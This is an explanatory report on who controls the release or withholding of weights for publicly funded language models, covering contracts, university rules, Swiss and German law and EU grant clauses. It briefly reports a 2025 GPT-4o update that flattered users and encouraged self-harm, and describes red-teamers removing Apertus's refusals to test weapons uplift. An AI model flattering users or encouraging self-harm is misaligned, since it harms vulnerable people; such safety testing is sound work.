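# Who can decide to withhold weights in state-funded language model projects

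## What releasing weights means and which parties stand behind a public model

A state-funded language model is an AI system for reading and writing text, built with public money by a university, research institute or consortium, usually to give a country or region a model that handles its own languages well. Examples include Sweden's GPT-SW3, France's Lucie, Portugal's Amália, Switzerland's Apertus, the Netherlands' GPT-NL and the EU-funded OpenEuroLLM. Most such projects come with a promise that the builders will publish the trained model for anyone to download.

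Someone has to decide whether to keep that promise. Who decides depends on ownership, contracts (many of them unpublished), budgets, the law and, more than one might expect, who holds the login credentials.

### What is in the file

Publishing a model means publishing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes weights as a mathematical representation of the patterns and language skill that a model picked up from its training text. A modern large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. They stay fixed after training, and the software uses them to compute an answer when a user types a question. Anyone who has the file of weights and some fairly standard software can therefore run the model without the organisation that trained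 it.

According to a report on openly available models by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, someone who has a model's weights can train it further on new text (fine-tuning), for instance in a language that the original data lacked. They can also store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, remove some of them, or merge the model with another one. All this takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. They can also run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital, for example, never has to send patient records to the developer.

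The same freedom lets people make harmful changes. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that such safeguards are much easier to remove when the weights are public.

Hardware limits who can use the largest models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of a server. Public projects tend to build much smaller models, and the cost of hardware is a weak barrier to using them. Lucie has 7 billion parameters and the largest GPT-SW3 has 40 billion. MamayLM v1.0, a Ukrainian model from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, comes in sizes of 4 and 12 billion and runs on a single graphics processor.

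### Why the decision has to come before the upload

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. The model had over three million downloads a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies.

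Microsoft has twice withdrawn a model after releasing it, and copies survived both times. In April 2024 its researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours because they had skipped a required safety test. By then, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In September 2025 Microsoft removed the code of VibeVoice, a speech generator, after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". A community mirror, *vibevoice-models*, links to a copy of the largest version's weights, which a user had uploaded one day before Microsoft took them down.

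Taking down published weights still has some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual misuse, and NTIA notes that heavily used or very large models tend to depend on commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal takedown requests. These measures do little about a seven-billion-parameter model that someone has already saved to a disk at home.

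Any power to withhold weights has to be used before the upload. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so the point does not come only from opponents of openness. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats irreversibility as the reason every step before release matters so much.

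NTIA observes that most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released. Whoever decides before the upload therefore has the most power over the weights, but has less evidence to go on than anyone will have later. Evidence that would have justified withholding the weights may appear only after release, when they can no longer be withheld.

### Degrees of access

One response is to publish in steps. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers try partial access first, watch for unexpected uses, and change their plans if necessary. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes any such arrangement by which part of a model people get, what they may do with it, and which people get it. For the weights of a public model, these arrangements follow a handful of patterns.

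An open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download under a licence that permits reuse. Portugal did this with Amália in July 2026. It also released the datasets and code, according to The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model*. An open release doesn't require these, and many models described as open come with little beyond the weights.

Under controlled access, only applicants who identify themselves and accept conditions get the weights. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, first released GPT-SW3 this way in January 2023. *GPT-SW3 Pre-release* (Gillblad, 2023) offered the model to people who would commit to avoiding harmful uses and sharing what they learned. Each applicant had to accept a licence and pass a manual check, according to WASP, a Swedish research programme that supported the work. The weakness is that approved applicants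 get the same file that a public release would have given them. NTIA warns that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce.

GPT-SW3 is also an example of a delayed open release. AI Sweden opened the model to everyone in November 2023, almost ten months after the restricted version. Sahlgren (2023), in *Open release of GPT-SW3*, explained that the group had wanted to find problems in the models' behaviour and reduce the risk of misuse, and that after feedback from users it considered an open release "the natural next step". The January announcement had given no date or test for opening the model, and without either, a delay can grow longer without anyone deciding to extend it.

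Withholding weights means deciding before publication not to release them openly, whether permanently or temporarily. Norway's Mímir project trained 17 models to measure how much copyrighted books and newspapers improve a Norwegian language model. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) state in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* that the models trained on the copyrighted material will not be made public and will be used only for the study. Judging by the training runs they list, this applies to 13 of the 17 models.

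Withdrawal means taking down weights, or a service that runs on them, after publication. The French government backed Lucie through its France 2030 investment programme, and the consortium behind it opened a public chatbot in January 2025. The chatbot was soon telling users that cows lay edible eggs. Guy (2025) reported in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* that it went offline within days, and that Linagora, a software company in the consortium, said it had released the chatbot "prematurely". The withdrawal covered only the service. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) presents the model and its training data as open resources, and OpenLLM-France's *Lucie LLM* collection on Hugging Face still lists the weights.

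### The chain of parties

A public model usually has a ministry or research agency at one end and an employee with an upload account at the other.

The public funder signs a grant agreement, which is its contract with the organisations that receive the money. In EU projects, the public body that signs, such as the European Commission, is called the granting authority. Each organisation that signs and receives funds is a beneficiary, and one of them, the coordinator, leads the consortium and deals with the funder. In grant law, "results" means whatever the project produces, including model weights. The partners also sign a consortium agreement among themselves, to which the funder is not a party. A computing centre supplies machine time, often on its own terms, and data suppliers (publishers, broadcasters, libraries) provide text on theirs. The remaining party is the staff who can upload files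 to Hugging Face.

Mímir shows nearly the whole chain of parties behind a public model, although this account relies on the researchers' own paper and not on a signed contract. In late 2023, Norwegian rights-holder organisations complained to the government about the use of their works in training language models. The Ministry of Culture and Equality then instructed the National Library to gather evidence for a possible compensation scheme, and the library formed a consortium with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Most of the copyrighted text came from the library's own legal-deposit collection, with the rights-holders' consent. Material from the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted came under separate agreements. Training took 270,000 processor-hours across the LUMI supercomputer, a cluster called Idunn and Google's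 cloud.

In that account, the National Library receives the ministry's instruction, leads the consortium and keeps the data. When a body has overlapping roles like these, it is hard to tell which role it is acting in if it declines to publish.

Ukraine's national model currently uses no public funding. According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, the telecom operator Kyivstar is financing and leading the technical work and will transfer the finished model to the state, so the funder and the eventual owner are different parties. The Ukrainian team is also adapting Gemma, a family of open models from Google. This makes Google another party to the project, because anyone who builds on another developer's weights has to comply with that developer's licence. Some licences impose few conditions, but Meta's licences for its Llama models contain restrictive ones, according to the *International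 AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Four kinds of power, and the upload account

The owner of the weights can publish or withhold them, unless a contract or law restricts that choice. In a consortium, several organisations may share ownership.

A party that owns no part of a model may still have a contractual right to object to its release. A consortium agreement can give each partner a period in which to oppose a publication, and a data supplier can license its texts on condition that the resulting model stays private. The strength of such a right depends on the wording, so it matters whether the signed text is available or only a template.

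Funders' power comes from their money. They can make publication a condition of payment, hold back an instalment, or decline to finance the next version. This power weakens as the project goes on, because a funder that has paid the last instalment has little left to hold back except future grants.

A state authority can also issue a legal order, which binds the developer regardless of its contracts. In the clearest recent case, the US government used an emergency export control directive in June 2026 to make Anthropic, a private AI company, take its model Mythos and a companion model offline (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 companies and institutions later that month. A government request, unlike an order, is not binding, but a developer may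 still comply with it. Reuters reported that OpenAI put off the full launch of GPT-5.6 in the same month because the government had asked it to.

Neither company had published the weights of these models. The order to Anthropic worked for that reason, since Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. The same directive, given to a university a week after an open release, would stop further downloads from the university's own page but would not affect existing copies.

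Practical control differs from all of these because it needs no legal basis. Whoever holds the account can publish the weights or withhold them, whatever the contracts provide. The public change log of one GPT-SW3 model, AI Sweden's *gpt-sw3-356m* (2023), shows a single account creating the licence file in January 2023 and replacing it on 15 November, the day before the open release was announced. Several organisations had supported the project, but one account was enough to change the licence. Nothing suggests that the account holder acted without approval.

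Models are sometimes released without approval. In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research institute, posted a trial version of a model called CKIP-Llama-2-7b. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* reports that the model gave its nationality as Chinese, and Ting and Chung (2023), in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*, report that it gave the date of China's national day when users asked about National Day. The institute took it down. WizardLM-2 is a more telling case because Microsoft did have an approval rule. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which summarises reporting by The Information, company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. The team published WizardLM-2 without that approval and said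 this was an oversight.

In practice, an employee also has more power to release weights than to withhold them. A superior can give the job to someone else the next morning if an employee refuses to upload a file. If an employee uploads it without permission, the superior can discipline the employee and delete the page, but the weights stay public.

### The usual grounds

Developers most readily cite misuse as a reason to withhold weights. Gillblad mentioned hateful, offensive and misleading text when AI Sweden restricted GPT-SW3, and the same announcement raised the sensitive personal information that a model may have absorbed from its training text. In Mímir, copyright was the deciding reason. Security concerns include both the danger that a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons and the state's interest in keeping a capability from rivals. Security was the ground for the order against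 Anthropic. Partners who hope to sell access to a model also have a commercial reason to withhold it, since selling access is harder once anyone can download the model for free. Some models are also not good enough yet, such as Lucie, which answered 17 when asked to multiply 5 by the sum of 3 and 2.

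## How a university or research institute decides

When university staff train a model, their employer usually owns it and has the default right to publish or withhold it, but tends to leave the decision to the professors in charge. The Swiss model Apertus is a useful example because both universities behind it have published rules on software, and the team described in unusual detail what it checked around the first release in September 2025.

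### What there is to own

Copyright is the normal way to own software, but it is doubtful whether it covers model weights. European copyright law generally protects a person's own intellectual creation. Engineers write the training code and select the data, but an automatic optimisation process sets the numbers in the weights file. A developer could argue that selecting the data and settings is enough human input for the weights to qualify, and the question is not settled.

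Trade secrecy is a stronger legal basis for withholding weights. It protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights can qualify if the project restricts who can copy them, but they lose this protection once they are openly released.

Possession of the file matters more for withholding than either right. Copyright would matter after a leak. The university could discipline an employee who leaked the file, but without copyright it would have much less recourse against strangers who passed copies on.

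Under Swiss law, who holds the rights to a model's weights can depend on how the weights are classified. The *Federal Act on the Federal Institutes of Technology* (1991), or ETH Act, governs ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. Article 36 gives each school the exclusive right to use computer programs that its employees write as part of their job. It also gives the schools all other intellectual property from that work except copyright, which stays with the employees unless they agree to assign it.

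If weights count as a computer program, the school controls them. If copyright protects them as another kind of work, the researchers hold the rights and the school needs their signed agreement. If copyright doesn't protect them at all, the school has to rely on secrecy and its authority as an employer.

Article 31 of EPFL's directive on research contracts and technology transfer (EPFL, 2013, version of January 2025) makes the school the owner of "all rights" in the intellectual property that employees create in their work. The directive cites Article 36 of the ETH Act as the basis, but that article leaves most copyright with the employees. A university directive can't override a statute, so a researcher who contested the ownership of weights would have an argument, though an untested one.

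German copyright law gives employers the economic rights in programs that employees write on the job. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers programs that professors write on their own initiative.

Outside contributors complicate ownership further. At EPFL, the head of a research unit has to ask students, trainees and visiting researchers to sign over their rights in a project's results. This is a lot of work for a large model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the first version, lists ten affiliations, including IST Austria and several Swiss universities besides EPFL. A contributor who never signed could in principle object to releasing the weights or to withholding them.

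### Who signs off on a release

ETH Zurich lets the researchers who wrote a piece of software decide whether to publish it as open source, provided they meet certain conditions. The university still treats itself as the software's owner, according to *OSS at ETH Zurich* (Wang, 2025), a presentation by a member of its technology transfer staff. Wang gives freedom of research and publication as one reason for leaving the decision to the researchers.

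The conditions form a checklist of eight steps. The authors get approval from the head of their research group, who is the only person whose approval the checklist requires. They have any non-employees assign their copyright to the university, clear third-party rights, and check the licences on any code and data they built on. They choose a recognised open-source licence and comply with export controls, then add a copyright notice and upload the software.

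EPFL's directive has no comparable checklist. Under Article 33, software authors "can" report work with commercial potential to the technology transfer office, which then works out a strategy with the head of the research unit. The directive makes reporting compulsory for inventions. As far as this directive goes, a team can apparently give its model away without asking the office.

Other institutions keep more control. At GFZ, the German research centre for geosciences, anyone who wants to distribute software needs approval through a process that automatically involves the section head, the legal department and the technology transfer office. The University of Oxford requires approval from the head of department or a delegate. Under TU Delft's *Software license* guidance, by contrast, the university holds the rights by default but disclaims its copyright once staff have followed its guidelines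 and published. Wang describes a trade-off between risk and paperwork, with MIT, Stanford and Berkeley at the end where a central office approves each release.

All of these rules cover software, and a weights file is arguably closer to data. The ETH Board's *Template Guidelines for Open Research Data (ORD)* (2025) define research data as whatever the scientific community needs to validate findings, which could well include the weights that produced published test scores. Under the template, the institution owns the data, and the head of the research group decides, after consulting the contributors, whether to publish immediately, after a reasonable embargo, or not at all. The decision therefore falls to roughly the same people as under the software rules. The group leader must first check for legal obstacles such as data protection, copyright and contractual duties. The template is binding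 only once an institution adopts it.

These rules cover commercial reasons for delay in the most detail. EPFL tells researchers not to endanger a patent by publishing too early. Switzerland's research funding ordinance, in the text on droit-bilingue.ch, puts a similar duty on researchers and their employers.

Control over release also depends on the type of contract. Under a research contract with a public body, EPFL keeps the right to publish project results "in all cases". Under a service contract, the client owns the reports and specific data the work produces, and EPFL needs the client's permission to publish them. A ministry that commissions a model as a service could therefore have more say over its release than one that funds the same work as research.

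The step on export controls is the only published one that involves checking whether software could hurt people. EPFL arranges an ethical review of research projects, but it does so when it signs the contract, before there is a model to examine.

### Who decides about Apertus

EPFL's *Apertus*, the announcement of the first release, names EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) as the institutions that released the model, but no person or committee that approved the release. According to CSCS (2026), EPFL professors Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut lead the project with Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich.

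Apertus belongs to the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that the two schools run jointly. According to the initiative's *Organization* page, its steering committee drives the strategic direction, shapes the areas of activity and decides how to allocate resources. According to an earlier page, the committee could also appoint the scientific leads. Neither description mentions the release of models.

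ETH Zurich and EPFL have equal voting power on the committee, with three voting members each. Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra represent ETH Zurich, and Jaggi, Bosselut and Pascal Frossard represent EPFL. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS attends as an observer.

If the two project leads supported a release, blocking it by simple majority would take the votes of all four other members. A split along school lines would produce a tie, and the page gives no tie-breaking rule. A tie would allow the release if the team may publish unless the committee objects, but block it if the team needs the committee's approval. The published remit doesn't specify which arrangement applies.

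The committee also isn't separate from the project. The earlier page lists four professors as members, Jaggi, Bosselut, Klimovic and Krause, and the 2025 technical report names two of them as leads and two as advisers. If the committee had the same members when the team published Apertus, it had no outside view of the model, because everyone with a vote had a part in building it. The members may still have judged it soberly.

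The committee's clearest power is over the next version. It can refuse computing time or, under the earlier description, replace the people in charge. This power matters more here than in a project with a single product, because the team plans regular updates over the coming years. The schools released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, and each update will require a new decision about whether to release weights that nobody outside the project has seen.

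The founding promise of the Swiss National AI Institute leaves some room for withholding weights. ETH Zurich and EPFL set up the institute to run the Swiss AI Initiative, and it expects researchers to open-source their models "whenever possible", according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The announcement doesn't define what would make a release impossible or specify who would decide.

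### What the team checked

Hernández-Cano and colleagues did much of their safety work on Apertus before training. Because users can strip the safeguards from an open model, the team tried to keep dangerous or private material out of the training text rather than rely on the model to refuse requests for it.

The Apertus team removed pages from websites whose operators had told AI crawlers not to collect them. They applied the preferences of January 2025 to pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and in nine languages they dropped the 5% of documents that a classifier scored as most toxic. They also used Goldfish loss, a training method that skips some words in each passage to make the passage harder for the model to memorize.

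To test whether this last measure had worked, the team planted passages from old, freely usable books in the training data, some up to 128 times, and checked whether the finished models could continue them word for word. Overall, the models did no better on these passages than on books they had not seen. Of 10,672 test passages, the models reproduced 22 largely intact, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The result matters for release because a model that recites protected books exposes whoever publishes it to copyright claims.

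Hernández-Cano and colleagues refer to an assessment of the use of training data under Swiss law by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer. Both lawyers are also listed among the project's advisers, so this was specialist advice to the team more than an outside audit. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists many of the same advisers but not the two lawyers. Their absence alone doesn't mean that nobody checked version 1.5 for legal problems.

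The team first ran standard safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often a model goes along with harmful requests, so lower scores are better. The larger Apertus model scored 31.9, compared with 38.8 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and 6.0 for EuroLLM-9B, another European model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that Apertus did worse on this test than most other fully open models, and they did not set a score that it had to reach.

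Manual tests followed in five areas. The most serious was chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The testers first disabled the model's tendency to refuse, then asked it how to make weapons at home. The model produced fragments with ingredients that would sound credible to the general public. The testers judged that none of it was complete or specific enough to be more useful than sources people can find quickly. They also gave the model instructions that experts know to be dangerous, and it did not identify any of them as potentially useful for a weapon.

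They ran similar tests on military tactics and found nothing detailed enough to worry them. When they had the model write disinformation in less common languages, ordinary detection software consistently caught the text. The model generally refused to give information about private individuals.

Medical misinformation was the weak spot for Apertus. The model usually declined to confirm false health claims, but less reliably in languages with little training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues rated this risk "non-blocking for the release" because Apertus did much better than other open models.

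Overall, the testers found no issue that "would have warranted the delay of the model release". This wording, together with "non-blocking", suggests that the team regarded delay as a possible outcome. The report's account of these tests doesn't give a threshold for delay or name anyone who would have ordered it. The testers' reasoning suggests that weapons instructions clearly better than what a person can find elsewhere might have stopped publication.

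That is a reasonable way to measure the added danger of one more open model, but the comparison gets easier to pass as other developers publish more capable models. A team that always compares its model with those already available may never find a reason to withhold the weights, even if the overall risk keeps rising.

The 2025 tests also can't replace tests of later versions. The first Apertus handled only text, but version 1.5 can also take in images and audio.

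The team left some problems to be handled after the release. It opened a public page where users can report harmful answers. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus LLM Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) acknowledges that the model may produce personal data and promises a regularly updated file that users can apply to filter its output. It also requires anyone using the model to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims over that use. The schools evidently expected to face any legal trouble themselves, rather than the steering committee, which is a good reason to think the schools could also have refused to release the weights.

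### Whether the presidents or the ETH Board could step in

The president of each school has overall responsibility for running it and, under Article 29 of the ETH Act, for any issue that the rules don't assign to another body. No published rule assigns the release of Apertus to anyone, so a president has a reasonable claim to decide it. ETH Zurich's software policy suggests otherwise, but it is an internal policy that the university can change.

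A president could instruct staff not to upload the weights, but the instruction would bind only one of the two schools. Neither school's software rules cover what happens when the other wants to release them.

The ETH Board is above the presidents and oversees both schools. The Swiss government appoints most of its members. Under Article 25, the Board may issue recommendations to the schools and, "in justified cases", orders. It must consult the school first. It may also take suitable measures if it finds that a school has broken the law. The two presidents sit on the Board but must recuse themselves when it deals with such matters.

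So the Board could probably order a school to hold a model back. It would have to justify the order, and the consultation would take time, which is a problem if the Board hears about a release only a day before. The Board also allocated 20 million Swiss francs to the Swiss AI Initiative for 2025–2028, and may find it easier to use that money as leverage than to issue an order. There is no public sign that the Board or either president has ever tried to stop or delay Apertus.

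### Academic freedom as a limit

A board or ministry that wants to stop a university from publishing must take academic freedom into account. Article 20 of the Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research and teaching. Article 5 of the ETH Act repeats this guarantee for ETH Zurich and EPFL, and Article 14 adds that teaching staff carry out research "independently and on their own authority" within their mandate. The Article 14 guarantee covers professors and lecturers. It doesn't extend to everyone who trains a model, because the Act puts scientific staff and doctoral students in a different category.

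Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law guarantees freedom of research and teaching and gives the state no general power to restrict it. In a 1973 judgment on university governance, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the clause protects both producing scientific findings and passing them on. The state can restrict this freedom only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life.

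These guarantees plainly protect a paper about a model, but it is less clear whether they protect the model file to the same degree. There appears to be no Swiss or German ruling on this.

The best argument for equal protection is that other scientists need the weights to check the findings. If a paper reports that a model doesn't recite its training data, nobody else can test this properly without the weights. ETH Zurich's policy supports the argument because it bases the authors' right to publish software partly on freedom of research and publication.

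A weights file is a working tool as well as a research result, and people can use it without reading any of the research. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes an outside group building a public chatbot on the model, and quotes Jaggi saying that anyone can build on Apertus "without asking permission". That freedom is a large part of the model's value, but providing it looks more like distributing a product than scholarly communication.

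Universities already treat papers and software differently. EPFL's contracts with companies always preserve its right to publish the scientific results, usually after a delay for a patent application. The same directive allows EPFL to grant the company an exclusive licence to software written specifically for the project. Wang lists publishing the research while keeping the software proprietary as an option for ETH Zurich's work with industry. If a university can agree by contract not to release software without giving up academic freedom, it is hard to argue that this freedom always includes a right to release it.

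The Mímir researchers in Norway likewise published their findings but not all of their models.

Academic freedom probably covers the release of weights but protects it less strongly than it protects a paper, so how far an authority may go would depend on what it orders. The Swiss constitution requires any restriction of a basic right to have a legal basis, serve a public interest and be proportionate, and a serious restriction needs a basis in a statute. A minister's phone call telling a professor to withhold weights would have no legal basis. An ETH Board order that delayed a release for two months, or required controlled access, would be much more likely to meet these requirements than a permanent ban. However, the Board's general power to issue orders may be too vague a basis for any of these orders, because the Act doesn't mention publication in that context.

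Academic freedom protects researchers less in disputes inside the university. The university has statutory rights in what its employees make, and a large model has many authors who may disagree. If Jaggi wanted to publish the weights and Schlag did not, each could appeal to academic freedom.

That freedom also includes the choice not to publish. A research group that finds something alarming in its model can withhold the weights even if a ministry wants them released, unless the university has already promised to publish them in exchange for a grant.

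## What an EU grant lets the funder require or refuse

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 European universities, research institutes, companies and computing centres that is building language models for all the EU's official languages and several others. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. The European Commission funds the project through Digital Europe, a programme for building up and deploying digital technology.

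As the granting authority, the Commission could require the partners to publish weights they would rather withhold, or refuse permission for a release they want. Its power to do either depends on the grant agreement. The funding call and the Commission's template for the agreement are public, but only the signed agreement binds the partners, and OpenEuroLLM's may differ from the template.

### The licence in the call text

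In its call document *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), the European Commission offered up to €25 million to scale up an existing European model and release it "under an open licence". The grant covers half of the partners' costs, or three quarters for small and medium-sized companies. In return, the partners must make all the relevant components of the model available, including training data, algorithms and weights.

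The call then limits this promise. "To consider security concerns", an entity based in the EU and not controlled by any outside country will license the model "to European actors meeting the necessary conditions". The Commission had not yet chosen this entity but suggested the AI-on-Demand platform (an EU-funded site for sharing AI tools), a future consortium of member states, or another body proposed by the partners.

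An open licence normally lets anyone in the world use a model, whereas a licence for approved Europeans is a form of controlled access. The Commission may have meant that a European body would publish the model for everyone, with "European actors" describing the main audience. The security measure would then be to keep the rights under European ownership, so that no foreign owner could change the terms later. Or it may have meant that licensees would get every part of the model, but only Europeans who passed some check could get a licence.

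The wording favours controlled access. If everyone could have the model, users would have no "necessary conditions" to meet, and having a European licensor would not stop a hostile user. But the topic's title describes the model as "open-source", and the usual definition of open source rules out discriminating between users by nationality. The European Commission's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (2024) copies the description on the EU's funding portal, which leaves out the words "meeting the necessary conditions". Neither version lists any conditions.

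The Commission amended the call document on 21 May 2024, eight days before the application deadline. In its notice, it described a minor update to pages 15 and 25 that left the topic conditions unchanged. I searched for the amended document but did not find it. In the original, the licensing passage is on page 14 and page 25 covers how evaluators score proposals, so the update probably didn't affect the licence.

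Searches also found no announcement of a chosen licensor. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports that the project and a partner project had released reference models with 2 billion parameters, and that an 8-billion-parameter model would follow "by next summer". It doesn't name a licensor or the released models' licence, which would normally appear on their download pages. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes the planned models as "truly open", and OpenEuroLLM (2025) refers to "fully open LLMs". These descriptions show what the partners intend, but not who will be allowed to download the larger models.

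EuroLLM-22B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index (2026). Despite the similar name, it comes from a different project than OpenEuroLLM, so its licence has no bearing on OpenEuroLLM's.

### What the security restrictions add

The call applies Article 12(6) of the Digital Europe Regulation, which lets the Commission restrict, for security reasons, who takes part in AI projects. Section 6 and Annex 2 of the European Commission's call document require partners to be established in the EU, in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, or in another country associated with the programme. Countries in this last group first had to pass a security assessment, and none had passed when the call came out.

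A company established in an eligible country but controlled from elsewhere can still take part if it gives a guarantee. The guarantee has to show that the company has taken measures to keep its participation from harming European security, and the authorities of the country where the company is established have to approve it. AMD Silo AI appears to need such a guarantee because its owner is American.

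Article 12(6) is about participation, but invoking it also activates contract terms about the weights. Section 10 of the call lists which of the contract template's optional clauses apply.

| Optional clause | Applies to OpenEuroLLM's topic | What it means for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on transfers and licensing | Yes | The Commission must approve certain licences outside the eligible countries |
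| First exploitation in eligible countries | Yes | The first use beyond the project must take place there |
| Dissemination of results | Yes | Partners must make results public, with exceptions |
| Additional dissemination duties | No | The call adds no stricter duty to publish |
| Access to ensure continuity and interoperability | No | The duty to publish under open-source licences does not apply |
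| Access for EU policy and in public emergencies | Yes | EU bodies can obtain access, and outsiders can in an emergency |

In the template, only the clause on continuity and interoperability requires partners to put results online under open-source licences. The Commission left that clause out of a funding call for an open-source model, so the promise of an open release depends on less specific parts of the contract.

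The main provision is Article 11 of the European Commission's *General Model Grant Agreement for the Digital Europe Programme* (2023). It obliges the partners to carry out the project in line with the conditions of the call and with Annex 1, the project's own work plan, which becomes part of the contract. If OpenEuroLLM's Annex 1 commits the partners to publishing the weights under a named open licence, withholding them would be a breach. If it instead repeats the call's wording about European actors who meet conditions, an unrestricted release could breach the agreement.

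The duty to exploit results first in Europe could delay a release. In the template, exploitation means using results beyond the project, such as in a commercial product or a public service. Once the weights are online worldwide, nobody can control whether a European company builds the first product. The partners could satisfy the rule by putting the model into service in Europe before uploading the weights. The template sets no minimum period between the two, so a few days might be enough.

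Another clause is meant to stop outsiders from controlling the weights. Partners must ensure that no ineligible country, or entity from one, can control or restrict the results. They may not use existing technology that would bring such restrictions unless the Commission agrees. A project under this contract would therefore have trouble building on Meta's Llama models, which have restrictive licences.

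Later Digital Europe calls can include the same restrictions. In its work programme for 2025 to 2027, the European Commission (2026) applies Article 12(5) and 12(6) "where appropriate", as in earlier years.

### Confidential and classified results

Article 13 of the template covers material labelled in writing as sensitive. The Commission and the partners must keep it confidential during the project and until a date the contract sets. The article doesn't specify who can apply the label.

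A partner that wanted to keep weights private could try labelling them sensitive. The Commission could also try this against the partners' wishes. It could argue that under Article 37 the main terms of the contract override the work plan in Annex 1 where the two conflict, so a confidentiality duty under Article 13 would prevail over a promise in the plan to publish. However, the Commission would struggle to defend the label in court if it applied it just before a release and without a reason.

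The Commission has a clearer power over material with a "security recommendation". Under the programme-specific rules in Annex 5 of the template, partners may need its written approval before they disclose this material. A security recommendation for the weights would therefore amount to a veto over their release. The call document lists examples of security measures that the Commission may add to a contract, such as a security advisory group, limits on the level of detail, or the use of a fake scenario. These suit a report on weaknesses in a power grid better than a weights file, which the partners can't publish in less detail. OpenEuroLLM's first-year report doesn't mention any security recommendation.

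Classified information has stricter rules. Partners can't show it to anyone outside the project, or even to other participants, without the Commission's explicit written approval. The call provides for security scrutiny of projects that involve EU classified information, and rules out funding for any that involve top secret information, the highest level. A language model trained on public web text would not normally involve classified information.

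Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a broader security check. Under Article 20 of its founding regulation, applicants assess their own proposals for security issues, and the Commission or another funding body reviews any proposals that raise them. The reviewers can clear a proposal, add security requirements to the contract, or advise against funding it.

These requirements can limit who sees a deliverable, an output that the partners formally submit to the funder. Horizon projects mark each deliverable as public, sensitive or classified. A public deliverable can go online, while a sensitive one can be seen only by the partners, the EU institutions and anyone else the contract allows. If the weights are a deliverable, marking them sensitive keeps them from the public. Often the deliverable is only a report about the model, and restricting the report does not by itself stop the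 partners from uploading the weights.

This scrutiny is limited as a safeguard because it takes place before the grant begins, when reviewers have a plan but no model to test. They can see that a team intends to train on chemistry papers, for example, but not whether the trained model will give useful advice on making a nerve agent.

### When a licence needs approval

The Commission does not own the weights. Article 16 of the template leaves ownership with the partners, and Annex 5 assigns each result to those who generated it unless the consortium agreement provides otherwise. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, but these rules apply either way, because the definition of results covers information "whether or not it can be protected".

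Even so, the Commission has some control over where the weights go. Under the clause on transfers and licensing, partners need its prior approval to transfer ownership of results "or grant licences" to third parties that are in ineligible countries or controlled by those countries or entities from them. The partners must identify the results, describe the planned use, and assess how the transfer or licence would affect European security or strategic autonomy.

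An open licence extends to companies in the United States and China, so the clause, read literally, lets the Commission refuse an open release.

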